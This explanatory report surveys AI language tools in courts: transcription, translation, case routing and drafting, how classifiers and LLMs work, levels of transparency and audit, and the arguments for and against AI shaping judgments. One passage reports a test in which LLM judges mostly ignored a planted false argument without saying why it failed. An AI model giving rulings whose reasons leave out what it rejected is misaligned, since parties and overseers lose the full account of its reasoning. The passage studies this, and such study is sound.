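# AI language tools in courts: transparency, legitimacy and the case for outside audits

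## What the tools do in courts, and what transparency, audit and legitimacy mean

Legal natural language processing (legal NLP) is the use of software to analyse or produce legal text, such as judgments, statutes, witness statements and parties' filings. Judges and court staff now use it to transcribe hearings, translate rulings, search and summarise documents, route cases and sometimes help word decisions. Researchers use the same methods to study how judges decide. People disagree about how far either practice should go, and about how much of the software people outside the court must be able to see and test.

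The software ranges from small programs that do one job to large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which are trained on very large amounts of text and respond to instructions in ordinary language. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) classifies uses of the software by who the user is (a judge, a lawyer or a member of the public) and by whether the work is a task, such as finding documents, or a judgment, such as deciding who wins. Producing a summary that a senior lawyer will check is a different technical problem from producing a ruling on liability, and mistakes have different consequences. Uses within a court also differ in how close the output comes to the decision.

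### From the transcript to the reasons

The tools furthest from the judicial decision transcribe and translate the court's record. India's Supreme Court uses speech recognition to transcribe oral arguments. It started with the large benches that hear constitutional questions and is gradually extending the practice to regular hearing days. People do the final check. The court also uses a program called SUVAS to translate its English judgments into regional languages. Judgments now appear in 18 of them, according to the Press Information Bureau's government briefing *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026). In March 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that 14 of the country's High Courts were using AI to translate judgments.

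Language tools also anonymise court rulings. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, publishes rulings as open data and has to keep people's identities out of them. Etalab, a French government data unit, built an open-source tool for this and describes it in *Pseudonymiser des documents grâce à l'IA* (2023).

Even an automated transcript can differ from what was said. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review of the UK evidence written for the Nuffield Foundation, points out that speech recognition can produce words nobody spoke and may work less well with some accents and dialects.

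Search and summary tools are closer to the judge's decision, since they affect what the judge reads. According to Sargeant, *VP Evans v HMRC*, a tax tribunal case of September 2025, is the earliest reported decision in England and Wales in which a judge acknowledged using Copilot. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents but did all the evaluation without it. Indian judges have a research tool, LegRAA, which extracts legal references from documents and organises research material. A second Indian system, SUPACE, which looks for relevant precedents and helps judges understand the facts of a case, was still experimental in February 2026.

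Sorting software decides, or suggests, where a case goes. Vie publique's *La Cour de cassation face au numérique et à l'intelligence artificielle* reports that the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, developed and put into use a program that proposes which of its specialised chambers should take an appeal. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals* describes Brazil's VICTOR project as a filter that sorts appeals by area of law and by whether they meet the constitutional threshold for a Supreme Court hearing. This second kind of sorting matters more than choosing a chamber, and can come close to a ruling, because an appeal that doesn't meet the threshold gets no Supreme Court hearing.

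In outcome prediction, which researchers call legal judgment prediction, a model receives a text about a case and predicts who won or what the court ordered. Courts make little visible use of it. Of the 45 tools in and around UK justice that Sargeant mapped, 12 serve courts and tribunals. Their functions range from transcription and scheduling to form processing and knowledge retrieval, with no mention of prediction. The Victorian Law Reform Commission presents prediction mainly as an aid to litigants deciding whether to bring a case. It also distinguishes general prediction, which estimates how cases of a certain kind tend to end, from "judicial analytics", which uses one judge's past rulings to forecast that judge's next one.

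Drafting is harder to classify. Koenecke and colleagues count drafting opinions among a judge's tasks, alongside retrieval and summary, and reserve the word "judgment" for things like determining liability. But the reasons are the part of a decision that the parties read, and they can include text written by a model. This happened in *Absa Bank v Masina*, a South African judgment of August 2026 about the repossession of a car. The borrower said that the bank had not credited some manual payments. According to Mawson's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (2026), the judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile the payments, put the result in the judgment, disclosed its source and vouched for its accuracy after checking it. The borrower lost. Other judges keep the model further from the operative text. US federal judges have been trying generative AI on jury instructions, procedural histories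 and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

### Classifiers and large language models

A program that routes appeals is usually a classifier: it reads a text and picks one label from a fixed list. The French routing program is of the kind that learns from past cases. In outline, such a program comes about like this:

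1. The developers collect past appeals together with the right answer for each, here the chamber that heard it. Court records sometimes supply the answer. Where they do not, people have to read the texts and attach labels by hand, which is called annotation.
2. They put some of the cases aside, and the program does not see these during training.
3. The program turns each remaining text into numbers, guesses a chamber and compares the guess with the label. It then shifts its internal settings, called weights, a little in the direction that would have made the guess better. It repeats this over the whole collection, many times.
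4. The developers run the finished program on the cases they put aside and count how often it is right.

The count usually ends up as a score or two. Suppose 100 of the test appeals belong to the labour chamber. The program sends 80 appeals there, and 60 of those are correct. Its precision, the share of its choices that were right, is 60/80, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the true labour appeals that it found, is 60/100, or 0.60. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score:

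F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

That gives 0.67 here, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An Australian classifier that matches requests for free legal help to the right area of law scored almost the same overall, 0.671, in a 2021 study by Mistica and colleagues that Sargeant summarises. Its score for older people's requests was 0.540, a difference that the overall score doesn't show.

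Developers usually take a model that has already learned general patterns of language, such as BERT, and train it further on a smaller set of legal examples, which is called fine-tuning. The finished classifier has weights that reflect which patterns of words went with which label in the past, but it contains no statement of the law. The weights stay the same until someone retrains it.

An LLM works differently for the user. It has learned to continue text, and the user steers it with a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language, often with documents attached. Nobody has to collect labelled cases first. Much of its appeal is that the same model can summarise a witness statement and then propose a paragraph on costs. But because step 4 is no longer part of making the tool, a judge can also use an LLM for a task on which nobody has tested it.

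Many legal products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a store of documents before it answers, so that the model works from actual statutes and cases. This reduces hallucination, the production of fluent statements that are false or invented, but Sargeant notes that neither retrieval nor fine-tuning can eliminate it.

A court seldom controls the model it is using. ChatGPT and Copilot run on their suppliers' systems, and a supplier can replace or adjust the model. The same prompt may then give a different answer, and an earlier test may no longer describe the tool. There is often also a layer around the model that, as Koenecke and colleagues explain, adds instructions or filters inputs and outputs, and this layer can change too.

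### Using a tool and studying a court

A court registry and a university can use the same classifier, and arguments about one use are often confused with arguments about the other. Inside a court, the output is used in a live case, so a wrong label sends someone's appeal to the wrong place. Outside researchers run the software on decisions that judges have already made, looking for patterns across hundreds or thousands of them. Macquarie University, for example, designed a program to analyse how judges of Australia's Federal Circuit Court decided migration cases. A mistake in this kind of research distorts a finding about the court but does not change anyone's ruling.

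A model that "predicts" judgments may be a research instrument with no role in the courtroom, and a good result from it is not by itself a proposal to automate judging. But the same methods can also be used in practice. Litigants can buy analyses of past rulings to use in pending cases, and a court system can apply the methods to its own staff. The Victorian Law Reform Commission cites a platform in China's Jiangxi province that compares each judge's activity with that of colleagues.

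### Transparency and audit

People who ask for transparency about a court's software may be asking for different things. The least demanding is disclosure of use, which means saying that a tool was used and what it was used for. The judge in *Masina* did this in one sentence.

The next kind of transparency is openness about how the tool was built and tested, including the underlying model, its training data, who labelled the data and on what instructions, which cases the tool was tested on, and how it scored. Such disclosure is limited in the UK. The type of model is disclosed for only 13 of the 45 tools in Sargeant's map.

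The most demanding kind of transparency is an explanation of why the tool gave a particular output in a particular case. A program built from hand-written "if-then" rules allows this, because a reader can trace the steps from input to result. With a trained classifier, analysts can estimate which words pushed a text towards its label. An LLM will produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is also generated text and may not match the computation behind the first answer. A court can be transparent at one of these levels but not the others. For example, a litigant may know that a judge used Copilot but not how well it summarises tax documents.

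An audit is a structured test of a system against stated criteria, and audits differ in who runs them:

- In an internal audit, the body that built or operates the tool tests it.
- In a commissioned audit, the owner pays someone else to do the testing, and normally agrees the scope and the terms of publication. It counts as an outside audit only if the findings reach people beyond the owner.
- In an independent outside audit, the testers neither built nor run the tool, do not answer to its owner, choose their own questions and publish what they find.

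Sargeant found public evaluations for only 7 of the 45 UK tools. Government bodies carried out 3 of them, on government tools, academics carried out another 3, and a vendor commissioned the last. Academic evaluations are not necessarily independent. For example, universities carried out the Australian study of legal-help requests with Justice Connect, the charity that runs the tool.

What auditors can examine depends on the model. The makers of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini do not release the weights or the full training data, so outsiders can only test behaviour by feeding in cases and studying the output. With open-weight models, they can also examine the weights. A few fully open models come with the training data, or the means to reconstruct it. Nearly all UK justice tools whose underlying model has been disclosed use a closed one.

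### Legitimacy and procedural justice

Legitimacy has two meanings. In the normative sense, a court is legitimate if its authority is rightful, meaning that the law gives it the power it uses and it uses that power in ways that can be justified to the people bound by it. In the sociological sense, a court is legitimate if people believe its authority is rightful and so tend to accept its rulings, including the ones they dislike. A court can have either kind of legitimacy without the other, as when a popular court exceeds its powers. Surveys can measure only what people believe, so they cannot settle whether a court may hand part of its work to software, which is a normative question.

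Procedural justice is about how fairly a court reaches its decision, regardless of whether the decision is right. It usually includes a real chance to put one's case, a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment and understandable reasons. The term also covers how fair the process seems to people, who can lose and still think the hearing fair. Much of the empirical work studies this perception by asking people how fair a process felt, or how fair an imagined one seems. There is little such research on AI in UK justice. Of the 48 UK studies Sargeant collected, 10 had public trust, perceived legitimacy or the acceptability of AI as a main subject, and 33 did not address these questions at all.

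### How widely courts use the tools in late 2026

AI use is common, though much of it is occasional. The best figures for judges come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a Northwestern University survey of US federal judges in late 2025. Of the 502 randomly chosen judges who received it, 112 (22.3%) answered, and they may not be typical of those who did not. Of the respondents, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% did so daily and another 17% weekly, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026).

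State and local courts in the US appeared slower to adopt AI. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports that 17% of 443 judges and court professionals surveyed in March and April 2025 said their court was using generative AI. That figure is more than a year and a half old and measures use by courts, while the federal survey measured use by individual judges, so the two are not directly comparable.

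In England and Wales, judges have had Copilot Chat on their own platform since April 2025. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that pilots there have covered summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (9 October 2026) commits judges to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". In June the government had announced AI assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crime; the planned pilot covers analysing case material, legal research and identifying cases ready for trial, as Scottish Legal News' *England* reports.

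India has some of the largest deployments, especially in transcription and translation, but their size is hard to judge from outside. DAKSH's *AI for Justice* (2026), a report on AI adoption in India's courts, found deployment "ad hoc and poorly documented", often in pilots with little information about the vendors.

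## The case for using AI tools in courts

Supporters of AI in courts ask critics to compare the tools with courts as they are now. Cases can wait for years. Judges decide similar cases differently, their stated reasons may not be their real ones, and many people come to court without a lawyer. Supporters argue that refusing useful software also harms people, although this harm is harder to trace than the harm from a software error.

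### Delay

India's backlog is the starkest example, with more than 58 million cases pending in November 2026, according to Mohanty's *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (2026). In July, the law minister had put the total at 56.4 million, with more than 10,000 Supreme Court cases over ten years old, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). Thyagarajan reports in *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* that 81,275 cases in the district and subordinate courts were more than 30 years old. After 30 years, witnesses have forgotten or died, and even a correct ruling may be of little use to the winner.

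In England and Wales, the Crown Court had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, up from 38,341 at the end of 2019. Open cases in the magistrates' courts rose from 223,577 to 380,230 over the same period, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). People are also waiting longer. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) shows that the median age of an open Crown Court case rose by 23 days, or 14%, during 2025. However, the Crown Court backlog fell in early 2026, its first quarterly fall since 2023, according to the Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026).

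A fairly small gain in speed could matter here. The Crown Court received 120,693 cases in 2025 and completed 114,490, so it would have kept pace by completing about 5% more. Returning the backlog to its 2019 level would take much more, since it is about 42,500 cases above that level, more than a third of what the court completes in a year.

Supporters expect the benefits to come from using AI for the tasks surrounding a judge's decision. Sargeant reports that Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, has described judges using AI for transcription, searching emails and files, and finding inconsistencies in their own draft judgments. Judges also use it to check anonymised rulings for combinations of details that could identify someone. In India, the Kerala High Court told every court in the state in October 2025 to record witness testimony with a transcription tool called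 Adalat AI, according to DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab (2026).

Software does not remove every cause of delay. Mohanty counts more than 7,300 vacant posts in India's district judiciary and nearly 300 vacant High Court judgeships, and quotes a retired judge who blames the backlog on slow appointments. Supporters can accept this and still want the tools, because a shortage of judges makes each judge's time more valuable.

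### Treating like cases alike

People in the same position should get the same result whichever judge hears their case. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens in bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Magistrates there decide whether people charged with the more serious misdemeanours can go home on a personal bond, a promise to return that requires no money up front, or must first post cash bail. The study used 22,361 usable cases from 2020 to 2025, decided by 21 magistrates. The data were mostly facts about the charge, the defendant and any criminal history. The study did not test an AI tool.

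The researchers use "algorithm" to mean a simple formula that a person can read. They used decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is 24 or younger. Several trees can fit one magistrate's record about equally well, so the researchers generated every good tree for each magistrate, a collection statisticians call a Rashomon set. They classed a case as unexplainable if every tree in the set got it wrong. About 18% of cases were unexplainable, ranging from 2% to 33% across magistrates.

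The researchers then set those cases aside and fitted one decision tree, at most five questions deep, to each magistrate's remaining cases. Each tree matched between 75% and 100% of the magistrate's decisions in these remaining cases, and 17 of the 21 trees matched at least 85%.

Those percentages overstate how rule-bound the magistrates were, because the researchers had removed the cases that fitted worst. For a magistrate with the average share of unexplainable cases, a tree that matches 85% of the remaining cases matches only about 70% of the full caseload (0.82 × 0.85), assuming it fails on the removed cases. Refusals were also so common, at 82.5% of all cases, that a rule of always refusing a personal bond would have scored well. The researchers therefore also report balanced accuracy, which gives grants and refusals equal weight. It was about 93% for Judge 4 and 75% for Judge 2, so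 simple rules describe some magistrates much better than others.

The rules also differed between magistrates. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite results in 94% of cases. Age mattered in all 21 magistrates' models, and the number of earlier warrants mattered in 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important variables in 12 of the models. This is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that those magistrates acted on race, since race can stand in for facts missing from the data.

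To compare outcomes more directly, the researchers took a case and found two similar ones, one before the same magistrate and one before a different magistrate. They repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. The same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which the researchers call close to random guessing. Some cases that looked alike must have differed in ways the data did not record, but these differences should lower both figures, so they do not easily explain the 21-point gap.

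The unexplainable cases complicate the argument for rules. The researchers read the records of 100 of them and traced every one to wrong or missing data. On one form, someone had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond. In another case, the defendant had missed court because they were in custody elsewhere. The magistrate knew this, but the county's data did not show it. Two family assault cases looked alike in the data but differed in the severity of the violence, and only one defendant got a personal bond. A formula based on the database would have missed all of this. A language tool might find some of it in a transcript, but much of it came out only at the hearing.

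Manchanda and colleagues want courts to use such models for training and guidelines, not to replace magistrates, and they insist on a human who can step in when the data are wrong or the case is unusual. Their findings are good evidence that the choice of magistrate matters, but they do not establish which magistrate's rule is right, and a tool that used a bad rule would apply it to everyone.

Experiments with LLMs give the consistency argument more direct support. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, but sympathy had some influence on the judges. In a second experiment, about which jurisdiction's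 law applied to a dispute, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors of fact or law. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Eric Posner gave in April 2026.

Posner does not conclude that the models are better judges. Law students, like the models, apply rules rigidly, and Posner asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" A supporter might answer that it depends on the task. People might well prefer a rigid answer when a court is choosing the applicable law, but not when it is considering a plea for leniency.

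### Human reasoning is opaque too

Manchanda and colleagues point out that judges are open to the same objection critics often raise against AI models, that nobody can see why they reached their answer. A judge gives reasons, but the parties cannot check whether those reasons produced the decision. An appeal court can correct a ruling, but it often defers to the first judge, and the correction may not change the judge's habits. Anyone can see how much weight a published formula gives each factor, test the formula on thousands of cases and change it if the results are unfair.

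This argument works best for simple formulas, and the researchers apply it only to those. They think criminal courts should avoid black-box systems altogether. An LLM is a black-box system, even if it gives reasons when asked.

Supporters of LLMs have to rely on a narrower advantage, the ability to repeat a test. A tester can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing only the defendant's name or nationality, and count how often the result changes. A human judge would notice the repetition. The Harris County researchers had to look for pairs of similar cases because they could not put one case before two magistrates. Repeated testing can reveal a bias, but it does not explain what causes it.

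### Help for people without a lawyer

Without an AI tool, someone who cannot afford a lawyer may get no help at all. Public funding in England and Wales has not grown to fill this gap. Legal aid spending fell from £2,156 million in 2010–11 to a low of £1,342 million in 2020–21, recovered to £2,240 million in 2024–25, then fell to £1,864 million in 2025–26, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026).

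According to Sargeant, cheap tools could explain the law in plain words and in several languages at any hour, and help people recognise that a problem with a landlord or an employer is a legal one. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, also sees promise in low-cost transcripts. Outside the courts, the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI arbitration platform, and such platforms could make rulings on private disputes faster and far cheaper.

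All this depends on the help being good. The best evidence that it can be is *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen professors of contract law at US law schools wrote questions like those students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. The professors and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, wrote short answers. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers, without knowing who or what had written them, and each time chose the one they would rather give a student.

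Law professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers. The preference was almost as strong for hypothetical cases, which require applying the law to new facts, as for recall questions. The professors tended to prefer longer answers, but length and style explained only part of the AI systems' lead. The strongest professor did about as well as the systems.

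The human comparisons date from August 2025. To rank newer models, the researchers used another LLM as the judge, which placed every model above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. On this task the LLM judge matched the professors' majority view about as well as the most representative professor did, but LLM judges have done worse elsewhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test based on a Polish qualifying exam, in which GPT-4o gave three models' papers 85 to 90 points, more than the human examiners had given, and barely separated the weak paper from the strong ones. The 75% preference among professors is therefore firmer evidence than the newer ranking.

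Results on other legal tasks are mixed. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 questions to 15 models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. The researchers also scored free-text answers from 0 to 1 for factual correctness against experts' answers, and no model scored above 0.45. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The models had no internet access or legal database, so a tool that can look up the law may well do better. But a person without a lawyer who asks a chatbot that can't look up the law will probably get similar answers, and is less able than the researchers to spot a wrong citation.

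A correct result can also come with thin reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three human annotators rated how comprehensive the models' reasoning was. Across 60 outputs, the ratings had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model had predicted the right outcome. A litigant or judge who needs usable reasons therefore cannot rely on a model's record of predicting outcomes. Any of these scores may also not carry over to real cases.

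### Does the time saved reach the parties?

The efficiency claim is the easiest part of the case to test, but few people have tested it well. Sargeant's review found that UK evaluations relied on users' own estimates of time saved and their satisfaction with the output, and did not independently assess whether legal problems were resolved faster. The review also found no UK study of the effects on people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process. It covered administrative, civil and family justice, so it does not directly test the claim that AI could shorten the Crown Court's queue of criminal cases.

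Users' estimates of the time they save are a weak measure because people may forget to count the time they spend checking and correcting. Even when a tool does save time, the parties may not benefit. Time a judge saves on summaries shortens cases only if the court can use it, and a trial also needs a courtroom, lawyers and witnesses. In the three months to June 2026, 25% of Crown Court trials were ineffective, meaning that they did not go ahead as planned. Faster summaries would not help when a trial stops because a witness is missing. In India, DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab found that many courts have no process for assessing the effects of AI, which makes it hard to know whether the tools improve efficiency.

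Supporters reasonably reply that the missing studies could have found benefits as easily as harms, and that people with pending cases suffer while courts wait for better evidence. Sargeant accepts that a faster and more accessible system "is itself a contribution to access to justice". Courts could also collect evidence by introducing a tool in some courtrooms first and comparing them with the rest on time to a decision, number of successful appeals and the parties' experience. An order that covers a whole state at once, like Kerala's, makes that comparison harder.

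The reply is most convincing for transcription, where someone can check the text against the recording. It is weaker for summaries and draft reasons, because a summary that leaves out a party's best point could change the result, and the court's figures would show only that the case had finished sooner.

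## The case against letting AI tools decide or shape judgments

Most objections to AI in courts concern tools that decide cases or influence how judges decide them, not tools that produce transcripts or translations. In *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2024) separate technical problems, which better models could solve, from inherent ones, which would remain even if software did legal work as well as people do. They first submitted the paper in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, so their technical points describe older models than those courts use now.

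### Judges make law as well as apply it

In common law countries, such as England, India and the United States, courts must follow earlier decisions on similar facts. A judge who settles a new point of law therefore makes a rule for other people's cases too. Valvoda and colleagues build their main objection on this:

1. Common law judges make rules that bind later courts.
2. Making a good rule takes moral and political judgement about what society needs now, as well as knowledge of past cases.
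3. A model that has learned from past rulings tends to look backward.
4. So a model should not take over the judge's role.

Their example is *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling. The justices had to interpret the Constitution while facing a moral dispute about abortion and a political one about the powers of the states.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who sees promise in AI for routine cases, shares part of this worry. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) said that the law often allows more than one right answer, and that machines can produce equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions. If they took all the decisions, the law might stop developing. The US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes a related point from Posner and Saran, who think it a strength that human judges can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad outcome.

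Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, consulted judges from several regions and reported their concerns in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025). Common law judges asked whether AI would make case law stagnate. Judges from civil law countries, which rely mainly on statutes, asked whether it would make them follow precedents that do not bind them, including foreign ones.

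The argument is strongest for the higher courts. Valvoda and colleagues accept that judges in lower courts mostly have to apply the law set by higher courts. A routine debt claim, for example, seldom makes new law. Step 3 is also weaker for an LLM than for a classifier, because a user can tell an LLM to compare the consequences of several possible rules. But someone still has to decide which consequences matter most, and a more capable model would not settle who has the authority to do that.

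### Judges owe the public reasons

A court can take away someone's money, home or liberty. People need to understand such a decision to challenge it, so whoever makes it must be able to explain it. Valvoda and colleagues concluded that the legal models of the time did not meet this requirement because they could not give reasons for their outputs.

Newer models have weakened this objection more than any other technical one. LLMs can write structured rulings, and they resist some bad arguments. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested eight models as judges in cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. The error got into only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), and three models produced 81 of them. The models had access to the correct record, but they may have remembered the case instead of checking it.

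The same test also showed a weakness in the reasons the models gave. With an ordinary prompt, the models openly corrected the lawyer's error only 9% of the time. A prompt that spelled out the judge's obligation raised this to 25%. Claude Opus 5's rates were much higher, at 53% and 84%. A ruling that silently ignores a false argument may still reach the right result, but the parties don't learn from it why the argument failed.

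Earlier models did worse in two tests. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, the models' average substantive accuracy on the Polish exam was below 40%, and the human examiners said one answer would be "disqualified outright" in real conditions. In *AR-BENCH* (2026), models had to find, classify and correct errors in judgments, and people did substantially better than the models on a sample of 150.

Part of the objection to AI rulings would remain even if they were well written. If an LLM can argue either side equally well, a persuasive ruling is weak evidence that the result is right. Human judges can also rationalise, but a higher court or the public can hold them to what they wrote.

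### Witnesses, moral judgement and invented law

Trials often depend on what someone intended or whether a witness is honest. Valvoda and colleagues argue that models cannot judge either well from text alone, and they recommend adding sound and vision. Many current models can process both, but this does not show that they can tell who is lying. The researchers acknowledge that this is hard even for judges in the room.

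Valvoda and colleagues also classify moral judgement as a technical challenge. Current LLMs can discuss a moral dispute at length, but there is no agreed test of whether they resolve it well, because reasonable people disagree about the answer. Making the models more capable may therefore not be enough to meet this challenge.

The objection that AI tools invent law has become weaker. Satterthwaite cites a 2025 study in which specialist research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. By April 2026, Vos thought events had largely disproved the claim that AI would never overcome hallucination (*Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, 2026). But courts still receive filings with fabricated citations, according to the University of Chicago Law School. A court can reduce the risk by checking every citation against a legal database, but that will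 not show whether a summary has left out important evidence.

### Power, fragility and accountability

The inherent objections apply even if models are good at law. One is that relying on a single system could concentrate power. Valvoda and colleagues count 3,174 judicial posts in England. These judges work separately and can check one another. If one system decided their cases, whoever controlled its settings would have influence over every case. Even a model that performed its tasks perfectly would carry this risk, because somebody would still choose its tasks and goals.

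In the most ambitious proposals, a few policymakers would set goals, such as reducing traffic accidents by 40%, and models would write and apply the rules to achieve them. People would have little chance to contest a rule in court and would have to complain to the policymakers instead. This would remove much of the separate check that courts now provide on those policymakers.

Automation could also make the legal system more brittle. A power cut or a cyberattack could stop many courts at once. A bad rule could spread before anyone had time to challenge it, because automated courts would make and apply precedents faster. Valvoda and colleagues worry particularly about land and contract law, where people plan around settled rules and a small error could do widespread damage. A model that never erred would not spread bad rules, but one that was only as accurate as human judges would still make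 mistakes, and could repeat each of them in every court that used it.

To limit these risks, the researchers recommend keeping a variety of decision-makers, whether human or machine. This conflicts with the supporters' argument from consistency, because several independent systems, though safer than one, may treat like cases differently.

The accountability argument starts from the premise that people must be able to identify who is responsible for a decision that binds them. If the decision is automated, the researchers, the engineers, the supplier or the court might be responsible. Valvoda and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars. Liability for these cars is least certain at the middle level of automation, where the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. A judge who is supposed to supervise a tool is in a similar position.

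They also argue that lawmakers should live under their own laws. A judge who makes a bad rule about tenancies may one day rent a flat under it. A model has no such stake, and the people who run the system are less exposed to the effects of its individual decisions than a trial judge is. This argument is weaker, since many judges will never face the situations they rule on.

### Judicial independence

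Satterthwaite develops an objection that concerns tools used by human judges as well as automated judges. The argument is roughly this:

1. Courts can check governments and powerful companies only if neither controls how judges decide.
2. People who design, train or configure a court's tools can influence the decisions those tools shape.
3. Governments and companies do much of that work.
4. So a court that relies on their tools can lose some of its independence, even if its judges sign every ruling.

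Software can influence a case before a judge reads the file. A Warsaw court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about Poland's software for assigning cases to judges. In a single draw, the software gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others. Outsiders could not easily check it for error or manipulation because its source code was not public. Courts in China use AI tools to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges a reason to conform to the tools' outputs.

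In a milder example from England, the Ministry of Justice will trial the AI assistants planned for Crown Court judges, Scottish Legal News reports. The ministry is part of the government, and the Crown Court hears prosecutions brought by the state, though this is not evidence of interference. Private suppliers create other problems. Trade secrets can prevent judges from finding out how a tool was trained, and a court that depends on one supplier may find it hard to leave.

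Satterthwaite proposes that judges choose and govern any tool that might affect their decisions, and that key information be made public. The argument therefore supports judicial control of assistive tools and does not require a ban. But judges would need enough technical help to exercise that control, and those who rely heavily on AI may lose some of their skill in research, drafting and reasoning.

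Satterthwaite goes further on final decisions, arguing that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires a human judge. Vos has leaned the same way on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees such a tribunal. A machine's response always depends on its programming and training, and a machine cannot feel empathy or show mercy. Vos concedes that upbringing and education shape people too, and he sees both sides of the question. Empathy is therefore the stronger reason to distinguish human judges from machines, and it matters more in sentencing than in calculating damages.

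### Trust and uncontrolled delegation

Most people cannot check a court's reasoning themselves, so they rely partly on the court's competence and integrity. If a judge hands work to a tool without clear limits or proper checks, people have less reason to trust the result. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, therefore concludes that uncontrolled delegation, along with opacity and biased data, erodes trust and may lead people to resist rulings.

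Two cases show where a limit on judges' use of AI might lie. A Dutch judge used ChatGPT to estimate the average lifespan of solar panels and the price of electricity in a dispute between homeowners, but did not publish the prompts or the full answers. In Colombia, a judge put answers from ChatGPT into a ruling about a child with autism. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, but said that AI cannot take over a judge's duty to assess evidence and give reasons.

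In the United States, a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in an election case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court said that AI must not replace legal judgment and that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource their work. This gives judges a reason to stay silent about using AI, since disclosure may draw criticism, but silence leaves the parties unable to check what the tool did.

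Flórez Rojas relies on legal analysis and case studies, which make the loss of trust plausible but do not measure it. Some of the most serious examples come from outside the courts, such as SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court in The Hague ruled against. Unlike the argument from concentrated power, this objection could weaken if people grew used to AI in courts. But their acceptance would settle only the question of sociological legitimacy and leave the question of normative legitimacy open.

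### Why automating lawyers is less troubling

Lawyers must also assess evidence and read people's reactions, so Valvoda and colleagues think the trial problem is about equally hard for both roles. The other risks are smaller for lawyers. A lawyer argues for a rule but cannot impose it, and an argument succeeds if it persuades a judge or another lawyer, which is easier to measure than whether a ruling is morally sound. Law firms choose their own tools, so one faulty product is less likely to affect everyone. Firms are also liable to their clients for malpractice, and a dissatisfied client can go elsewhere.

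This assumes the client has a choice. Satterthwaite warns that governments might replace free legal aid with cheaper AI programs, which would undermine the right to counsel for poorer people. Valvoda and colleagues see a related danger if one or two suppliers dominate the market.

Even so, they say that refusing to use legal NLP could be a moral failure, like withholding new medical treatments from patients. The comparison fits their position, because a doctor can favour a treatment for one condition and reject it for another. Besides the gains in access and consistency that supporters describe, they expect the tools to help with the growing volume of legal material. They prefer tools that assist people, and for now would not automate witness assessment, moral decisions or the justification of rulings.

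### Replies, and how far they go

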